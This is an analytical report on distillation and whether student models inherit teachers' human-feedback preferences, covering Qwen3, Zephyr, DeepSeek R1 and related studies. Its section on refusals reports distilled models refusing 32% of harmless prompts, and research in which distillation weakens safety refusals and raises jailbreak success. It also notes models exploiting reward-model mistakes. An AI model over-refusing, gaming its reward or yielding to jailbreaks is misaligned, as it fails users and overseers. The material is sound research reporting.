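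Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, so it probably shares many habits with Qwen3-32B that came from human feedback. These habits may cancel out when the two models' answers are paired, so such pairs may carry less human preference than the same number of verdicts from GPT-4o. But a student trained with SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers gets that model's habits in full, because the cancellation applies only to the pairs.

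The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen3-32B that used three kinds of reward: one from fixed rules, one from an earlier Qwen model that compared answers with a reference, and one from a reward model trained on human preference data. DeepSeek has also described using reward models to capture human preferences in the last stage of R1's training. Alibaba mentioned a "general reward model" when it released QwQ-32B, but didn't explain whose judgements that model had learned from.

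Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen3 changes which company's annotators indirectly influence the trained model. It may not fully remove the influence of OpenAI's annotators, since Alibaba could have used OpenAI's outputs at some point. The Qwen3 report names earlier Qwen models as the source of its synthetic pretraining text and doesn't name GPT or Claude as a teacher. That doesn't rule out their use, and some Alibaba researchers have published work that used GPT or Claude outputs.

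### Chinese papers and company documents

The widest survey of such work is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026), for which reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They concluded that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Chinese companies now sell or use software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

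Three of the papers show how the practice varies. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

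The Alibaba paper bears most directly on the chain behind SmolLM3 and Olmo 3. It reports that researchers at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, trained some Qwen models on GPT-4's outputs. It doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B that way, and a company with a large research staff can easily publish a method that its flagship team never used.

Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (July 2026) reports the findings of an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents on military research. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier intended for social media monitoring and content moderation. A military intelligence unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise source code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, because it couldn't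 let outside models handle classified material.

These systems probably inherited very different amounts of human preference. A summary of a program would carry little, while training data for content moderation could carry a good deal of Claude's sense of what is offensive or dangerous if Claude chose the labels. Neither review was about preferences, and some of the 300 documents are recruitment notices or government policies that describe no particular model, so a count of documents that mention distillation doesn't measure how many chatbots inherited human feedback.

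People also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both claims come from unnamed sources. Published papers can't resolve the disagreement, because a paper on a small student model gives little information about how a company trained its best model.

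### Why developers might not name their teachers

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic similarly forbids training competing systems without permission. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca, citing OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. LMSYS made its Vicuna demo subject to OpenAI's terms and said, without giving a reason, that it had no plan to release the 70,000 training conversations.

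The software company Databricks trained its first Dolly chatbot on the Alpaca data, and customers soon asked whether they could use it commercially. In *Free Dolly* (2023), the company explained that they probably couldn't, because of OpenAI's terms. To replace the Alpaca data, Databricks asked its staff to write new instructions and answers and told them not to use generative AI. More than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 of these, and Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on them.

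Dolly 2.0 is a rare case of a model with no known human preference data behind it, either used directly or inherited from another model. The research group EleutherAI trained its base model, Pythia, on text gathered before ChatGPT existed. People wrote the example answers, but nobody ranked any answers. Dolly 2.0 shows that a developer can get an instruction-following model this way, but Databricks didn't claim it was state of the art, so it isn't evidence that the approach can produce a competitive one.

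Other groups collected preferences directly from people and released them publicly. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues recruited over 13,500 volunteers, who wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages and supplied 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers also ranked alternative replies, so the dataset could support every stage of RLHF. The chip company Nvidia instead paid for annotators through Scale AI, which had also supplied OpenAI with feedback for text-davinci-003. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (2024) contains about 10,000 pairs of model-written answers, which people scored for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The HelpSteer2 team cited restrictions on commercial use as a drawback of preference data distilled from models like GPT-4.

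These developers had good reasons to be open about which models they used. Universities and non-profits want others to reproduce their work, and they seldom sell a rival to ChatGPT. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it presumably risked little by naming GPT-4o as Phi-4's judge. Developers who use Qwen3 can name it freely because Alibaba released it under a licence that lets people train other models on its outputs.

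If a company that sells a competing chatbot names GPT or Claude as a teacher, however, it gives OpenAI or Anthropic evidence of a breach of contract and may lose its access. A Chinese company that names Claude has a further problem, since Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to the model in China. Leaving the teacher out of a technical report carries almost no risk by comparison, as readers are used to reports with little detail about data. According to Reuters, Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, which suggests that they take the risk seriously.

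A developer's silence is weak evidence that it didn't train on a rival's outputs. Suppose half of all commercial developers did, and one in ten of those admits it. Then 47% of the developers who say nothing would still have used a rival's outputs, only three points below the original 50%. The published recipes also probably overrepresent small research models and underrepresent commercial ones, so we can't use the share of "yes" answers among them to estimate how common inherited feedback is in the industry.

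In the table below, "yes" means documents show human preference data somewhere in the chain, whoever collected it. The data may have had little effect on the student model.

| Recipe | Teacher | Route | Human preference data upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | text-davinci-003 | Imitating 52,000 answers | Yes |
| Vicuna (2023) | ChatGPT, through ShareGPT | Imitating about 70,000 conversations | Yes |
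| Zephyr (2023) | GPT-3.5-turbo; GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | Imitating answers; preference pairs from scores | Yes |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Imitating answers; preference pairs from ratings | Yes |
| Phi-4 (2024) | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo | Synthetic pretraining text; judged preference pairs | Yes |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong's bilingual examples (2024) | o1, GPT-4o mini | Imitating translated answers | Unknown: OpenAI has published little on how it trained these two models |
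| SmolLM3 (2025) | Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1; GPT-4o, through Tülu 3's data | Imitating reasoning traces; preference pairs | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 | Imitating reasoning traces; preference pairs | Yes, through Qwen3 and R1; unknown for QwQ |
| Dolly 2.0 (2023) | None; employees wrote the answers | SFT on about 15,000 human-written examples | No |
| Models trained on OpenAssistant's rankings (2023) | None; volunteers wrote and ranked the replies | SFT and RLHF | Yes, as direct labels from volunteers |

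## How much of a teacher's preferences does a student acquire?

A student can train on GPT-4's outputs and still acquire few of the preferences of OpenAI's annotators, because students imitate their teachers imperfectly. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by checking which of a teacher's habits appear in the student.

### Style and knowledge

A student quickly acquires its teacher's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT with roughly 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers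 as equal or better.

To find out what the students had learned, the team compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so the team also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely a student could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens of imitation data | Second ChatGPT answer |
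|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Imitation closed 97% of the gap with ChatGPT in the use of lists, but it lowered the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before imitating ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on coding and problem-solving tests did not improve either. The crowd workers often missed the errors because the answers were fluent and confident. In one example, a student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

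Knowledge did transfer when the training data focused on it. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same LLaMA model's score to 27%. So the broad dataset probably failed because it contained too little of any one subject.

The students also picked up ChatGPT's caution. With more imitation data, their text became less toxic and they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. The team concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, one can copy the other's persona without paying for annotation. This is close to inherited feedback. The features the students copied best, such as length, are also ones that annotators tend to reward.

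Still, a student that writes lists like ChatGPT's may be copying habits that ChatGPT learned from OpenAI's example answers or from pretraining. A cleaner experiment would train one student on a teacher's answers from before RLHF and another on its answers from after. The difference between the students would be what the annotators contributed. Gudibande and colleagues couldn't do this because they had access only to the finished ChatGPT.

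### What reasoning traces changed

More recent evidence weighs against the finding that imitation passes on style without ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation can produce large gains in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and work as an agent, using fewer exchanges than rival developers had collected from Claude. It also reports that a student of a frontier model can help people towards dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The report describes this research only briefly, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the findings are consistent with the heavy use of reasoning traces in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

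Two changes probably explain most of the difference. A short chat answer gives a student the result without the method, while a reasoning trace contains intermediate steps that the student can reuse on other problems. The base models are also much stronger than LLaMA was. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped more than extra imitation data, and they argued that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning helps it use them. If they are right, training on reasoning traces can bring out more abilities in a stronger base model.

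A student's size also affects how closely it follows the teacher. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate how similar answers to maths problems were on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1's students scored 3.25 at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.77 at 32 billion.

These gains in ability are poor evidence of inherited feedback, though, since a teacher rewarded only for correct results can pass them on too.

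### Learning from answers or from verdicts

Zephyr learned from OpenAI's models in two stages, first from dialogues by GPT-3.5-turbo and then from GPT-4's scores. Its improvement in the second stage could come from the AI feedback or from the switch to a better teacher.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these two explanations. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and a range of base models, including ones from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Their two-stage version worked as follows:

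1. They fine-tuned the base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each of the other prompts, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the student, and GPT-4 picked the better of the two.
3. They trained the student on GPT-4's choices with direct preference optimisation, the method used for Zephyr.

The one-stage version was the same base model fine-tuned on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no verdicts. The 10% split put the two-stage version at little disadvantage, because fine-tuning on all the prompts had turned out to be barely better than fine-tuning on a tenth of them.

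GPT-4 compared each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. For students fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, adding a second stage of training on GPT-4's feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, although the smallest Llama gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, matched or beat this two-stage training for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both teacher and judge.

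The first result probably occurs because a judge can only choose between answers that some model has written. In the formula for RLHF, training multiplies the student's existing probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a student writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than any other answer's. With β = 0.5, training raises its frequency to about 7 in 10,000. Training the student to imitate that answer can raise its frequency much further.

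Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers got a higher average reward than one that learned from 500,000 labelled pairs of its own answers.

That can't be the full explanation, because the feedback stage still added little when the pairs included GPT-4's answers. Perhaps training on the first tenth of the prompts had already taught the student most of what GPT-4's verdicts would have rewarded. The base model matters too. After two-stage training, Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons and Llama 7B won 45.0%. When each trained on preferences over the other's answers instead, they won 68.5% and 47.6%, so swapping the data made much less difference than the choice of base model.

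If Sharma and colleagues are right, developers could have got part of the improvement they credited to AI feedback by training on GPT-4's answers instead. A developer that trains on those answers and uses no AI judge may therefore acquire as much human preference as one that uses a judge.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the result doesn't carry over to human feedback. A contractor may not have the time or knowledge to write a detailed answer but can still prefer one when they see it, so human rankings add something that human-written examples lack. GPT-4 already writes the sort of answer that OpenAI's trainers ranked highly, so someone who trains on its answers gets the benefit of the ranking without repeating it.

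### Judges that favour their own students

In the one-stage version, GPT-4 was both the teacher and the judge, which may have favoured the students that imitated it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of favouritism. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used base versions of the students because another chatbot's outputs might already have shaped the instruction-tuned ones. The teachers then compared the students' answers and judged which were better.

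Let WR(i,j) be the share of contests that student i wins when student j's teacher is the judge. For each student, the leakage is

[WR(i,i) − A] / A, where A = [WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)] / 2

and the **preference leakage score** is the average for the two students. In other words, it measures how far a teacher's view of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' views. If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the rival judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%.

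That is roughly what happened between GPT-4o and Gemini, where the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. The scores were 16.4% and 21.9% between Llama and Gemini, and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, at −0.1% and 1.7%.

The score reflects only preferences on which the two judges differ, so a score near zero doesn't show that the students learned nothing from their teachers. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rate the same kind of answer highly, each will also rate the other's student highly, and the score will be small. Anything that both OpenAI's and Google's annotators reward will also cancel out, so the scores are a poor measure of how much human preference the students acquired in total.

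Much of the leakage came from surface features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, with Gemini 2.0 replacing Gemini 1.5 as the judge, the leakage score between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, which supports the guess that algebra solutions carry few preferences. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier that the team trained to identify a student's teacher was right 82.4% of the time.

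The preferences also persisted through a second round of copying. The team had the fine-tuned Mistral students write answers, trained fresh copies of Mistral on them and used the original teachers as judges again. The score was 23.6% for the first generation. For the second, it was 19.3% when the training answers were to the same prompts and 22.3% when they were to different prompts. This matters for datasets like UltraFeedback, which include answers from students of OpenAI's models. Both generations were Mistral, though, and a student with a different base model might have copied less faithfully. Mixing in human-written data reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

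The training method made a large difference to leakage. Students that trained first on human-written examples and then on a judge's choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of only 5.2%. When Li and colleagues showed a student four of the teacher's answers in its prompt, without any training, there was no positive leakage (−2.7%).

The leakage results cast some doubt on the comparison by Sharma and colleagues. They expected their evaluation to favour the two-stage students, because the same model with the same instructions had supplied both the training verdicts and the final marks. But the leakage results suggest that GPT-4 would inflate marks more for students that had imitated its answers, which could explain some of the advantage of plain fine-tuning. Human judges would be a better test of answer quality.

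The gap between 23.6% and 5.2% also suggests that a student acquires more of a teacher's distinctive preferences from its answers than from its verdicts. I would not read much into the exact ratio, because two judges that agree on most pairs will produce nearly the same labels, and the score doesn't measure the preferences they share.

### Preferences in unrelated data

Style is visible in the text, so a developer can rewrite or filter it. Subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data with no obvious connection to it, appears to be an exception. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated a version of their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and separators,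 then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

If human preferences spread like this between companies' models, a developer couldn't avoid them by copying only verified algebra. But the effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting model, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and a little training moves the teacher to θ₀ + δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

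δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. Copying the numbers therefore moves the student partly in the direction that the teacher moved. If δ was a small training step towards loving cats, the student takes a small step that way too. For a student with different starting weights, δ has no particular meaning, and the calculation gives no reason to expect a shared love of cats.

Zephyr does not meet this condition, and neither do most students that learn from another company's model. A student might meet it if its developer fine-tunes an open Qwen model on the outputs of another developer's version of the same model.

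Even with a shared starting model, the effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the add-on, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% at the best setting, but only if the system prompt matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, it was 12.9%.

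Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the original work established the transfer but didn't measure how its size varies with the change in the teacher. Ordinary imitation of visible text is a much better explanation for preferences that pass from one developer's model to another's.

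### Do refusals transfer?

Anthropic and some outside researchers seem to disagree about whether a student of Claude learns Claude's safety behaviour. Anthropic says Claude's "robust safeguards" against misuse "do not transfer" when an unauthorised developer distils it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues had earlier inferred that Qwen-Max, a closed model from Alibaba, had absorbed a significant part of Claude's "safety alignment mechanisms". They asked chatbots who had made them, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Qwen-Max often declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording strikingly similar to Claude's own.

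Both can be right if the student copied how Claude refuses without copying how reliably it does so. The test of Qwen-Max used questions about identity. A model that answers "I won't role-play, I'm Claude" was probably trained on some of Claude's text, but that answer doesn't show whether it would refuse to help with a cyberattack or keep refusing after the tenth rephrasing. Anthropic's claim is about robust protection, which depends partly on measures outside the model, such as monitoring for misuse and banning accounts. A student can't learn those measures from Claude's answers.

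What a student learns about refusing depends first on its training data. Gudibande and colleagues' students picked up ChatGPT's refusals because they were trained on ordinary conversations that people had posted, including some in which ChatGPT declined. A developer that wants Claude's coding ability will presumably discard examples in which Claude declines to write the code. Training only on helpful answers can even weaken the student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Those experiments used LoRA, so the effect may differ in size when a developer trains all the weights.

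Adding refusals to the data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The paper offers several possible causes, including that the student amplified small flaws in its teacher. Another possible cause is that the student sees the teacher's refusals but not the process that produced them. It may then learn to refuse when certain words appear, and fail to refuse the same request in different words.

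Reasoning distillation has had mixed effects on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared models before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Two Qwen models became harder to attack, and several others hardly improved. The success rate of one type of attack against a 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. That Llama had already received instruction tuning, so it had safety training that distillation could weaken.

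In some cases the student still refuses, but refuses the wrong prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.00% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where refusing would have been sensible.

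A student and teacher that behave similarly on everyday prompts can therefore differ greatly under attack. Suppose a teacher refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and its student refuses it 95% of the time. Both will refuse most people who try once. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 5% chance of getting past the teacher at least once and a 92% chance of getting past the student.

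Everyday behaviour matters more for inherited feedback. A student can acquire annotators' preferences about tone, length and ordinary refusals even if its safeguards fail under pressure. A developer that relies on these inherited preferences may need much less annotation to shape its chatbot's everyday behaviour, but may still have to do its own safety training.

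## Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of deliberately collecting outputs from OpenAI's models to train competing ones. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledges that its base model learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, through web pages containing many of their answers. The claim of deliberate collection remains unproven and rests on statements by OpenAI, US officials and unnamed sources.

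The dispute mostly concerns two models. DeepSeek released V3, a general chatbot, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, the following month. It built both on the same base model, V3-Base.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek said that R1 rivalled leading American models on a range of benchmarks and had cost far less to build. On 27 January 2025, technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in market value. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen a group extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, its paid service for software developers, in autumn 2024. The researchers believed the group might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Bloomberg attributed all this to unnamed people, and Microsoft declined to comment. Even if the account is accurate,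 it does not prove that the group worked for DeepSeek or that DeepSeek trained a model on the data.

OpenAI said publicly that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. The statement did not include the review's findings. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence about DeepSeek but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had closed the accounts involved.

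David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he didn't describe any of it. If Sacks was relying on what OpenAI had told him, his statement isn't independent evidence.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. It alleged that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", according to a Reuters story carried by The News. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised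 resellers of its services. DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The 2025 reports had mentioned only a possible link to DeepSeek, whereas OpenAI now named DeepSeek's own staff. But this is still one company's account of a competitor, and some of the behaviour has innocent explanations. Developers normally use an API by writing code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes testing closed models such as GPT-4o through their APIs and using GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two benchmarks, so DeepSeek also had an ordinary reason to send requests to OpenAI's models. Masking the source of requests looks more suspicious, although a company that only wanted to run benchmarks might also have had to get around the restrictions. The number and content of the requests would help distinguish training from testing, but these reports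 give neither.

It is also unclear which model the alleged collection was for. According to the Bloomberg story, OpenAI was warning about the next generation of R1. Any outputs that DeepSeek collected later in 2025 can't have contributed to the original R1, which it released in January.

Just Security notes that Anthropic made a separate accusation about its Claude models in the same month. By April 2026, some people in Washington were treating the original allegation as settled. In written testimony to the same committee, the policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model.

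DeepSeek's papers describe distillation, which may have added to the confusion, but the teacher models they name are DeepSeek's own. V3 learned from reasoning written by an internal version of R1, and DeepSeek also used R1 to train several smaller open models.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, before OpenAI's memo, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted by Scientific American.

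In the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and added no synthetic data. It had noticed, however, that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which might have passed on knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

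DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much of this text there was. V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even one part in 10,000 would be about 1.5 billion tokens. That is close to the 1.8 billion that Hugging Face used for the whole SFT stage of SmolLM3. But a model presumably learns less about how to behave from text scattered through pretraining than from the same amount in a final stage.

DeepSeek's published denial is about pretraining, and its reply to the referees, as Nature reported it, is about reasoning examples. Neither clearly covers ordinary chat answers or preference labels from OpenAI's models that DeepSeek may have used after pretraining. Those outputs are the most likely to carry the preferences of OpenAI's annotators. Both statements could be true even if DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4's cooking advice or its judgments about which of two poems was better. These papers contain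 no evidence that it did, and DeepSeek names its own models as the source of most of its synthetic data.

Outsiders have little to check these statements against. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, gives it no point for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek doesn't fully describe the data it used to train R1 from V3. In a separate document, DeepSeek says that it licenses proprietary datasets from third parties. Its statement about V3-Base doesn't mention licensed data, but both statements can be true if DeepSeek used that data for other models or at a later stage.

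### What the referees and replications show

DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the Nature paper, so readers can't check the company's account of it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, the first author of the Zephyr paper, was one of the referees. He told Nature that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but that results from other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek didn't need them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

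The replications support the claim that a developer can produce strong reasoning this way without copying a rival, but they can't show that DeepSeek did so. They weaken one reason for suspicion, the belief that such a cheap and capable model must have had help.

They also don't account for V3-Base's web data. A replication has to start from some base model, and the training data of recent base models probably includes chatbot answers from the web too. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another referee, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the starting point matters because DeepSeek's training method can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces some of the time.

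### R1-Zero and its verifiable rewards

Kambhampati's point is easiest to see in R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before R1. As DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, using questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The reward was

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy reward is a verifiable reward, worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format reward is given when the model puts its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

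R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared the reward for each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

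R1-Zero solved 15.6% of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition at the start of training and 77.9% by the end. If the model has a 15.6% chance of solving a particular problem, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If it has only a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%, and the model will rarely learn anything from the problem.

Web pages with solutions by OpenAI's models could therefore have helped R1-Zero, by making V3-Base better at guessing. DeepSeek itself credits the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data for V3-Base's ability to produce plausible solutions. We don't know how much of that ability came from text by OpenAI's models and how much from the far longer human record of worked problems. (Science News also states that V3-Base had traditional supervised training. In DeepSeek's papers, however, V3-Base is the model before SFT,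 and V3 is the one after it.)

R1-Zero's training gave it little chance to learn human preferences. No person or model compared its answers for quality, and apart from the required format, the rewards didn't depend on anyone's taste. R1-Zero could still have inherited some preferences from V3-Base. DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero began by describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, which makes a base model more likely to draw on the chatbot conversations in its training data. The accuracy reward wouldn't have removed a chatbot's style from correct solutions.

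R1-Zero did well on reasoning tests, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it performed poorly on writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek used people and other models to fix these problems in R1.

### From R1-Zero to R1

To train R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and first applied supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning. R1-Zero generated the original reasoning, and DeepSeek kept only readable attempts with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using their examples, and people checked the results.

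DeepSeek explains that users find reasoning more engaging when a model writes in the first person. R1 therefore tends to write "I", while R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or used no pronoun. The annotators decided how R1's reasoning should sound, although they didn't rank anything for this stage and so produced no preference labels in the strict sense.

DeepSeek then ran a first round of reinforcement learning with the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero's. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made R1 perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable answers. The reward represented that human preference with a formula and required no labels.

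DeepSeek then used the resulting model to help build a much larger SFT dataset of 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning examples that the model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek had V3 compare it with a reference answer. V3's own preferences matter less here than if it were asked which answer is better, since the reference largely determines the verdict.

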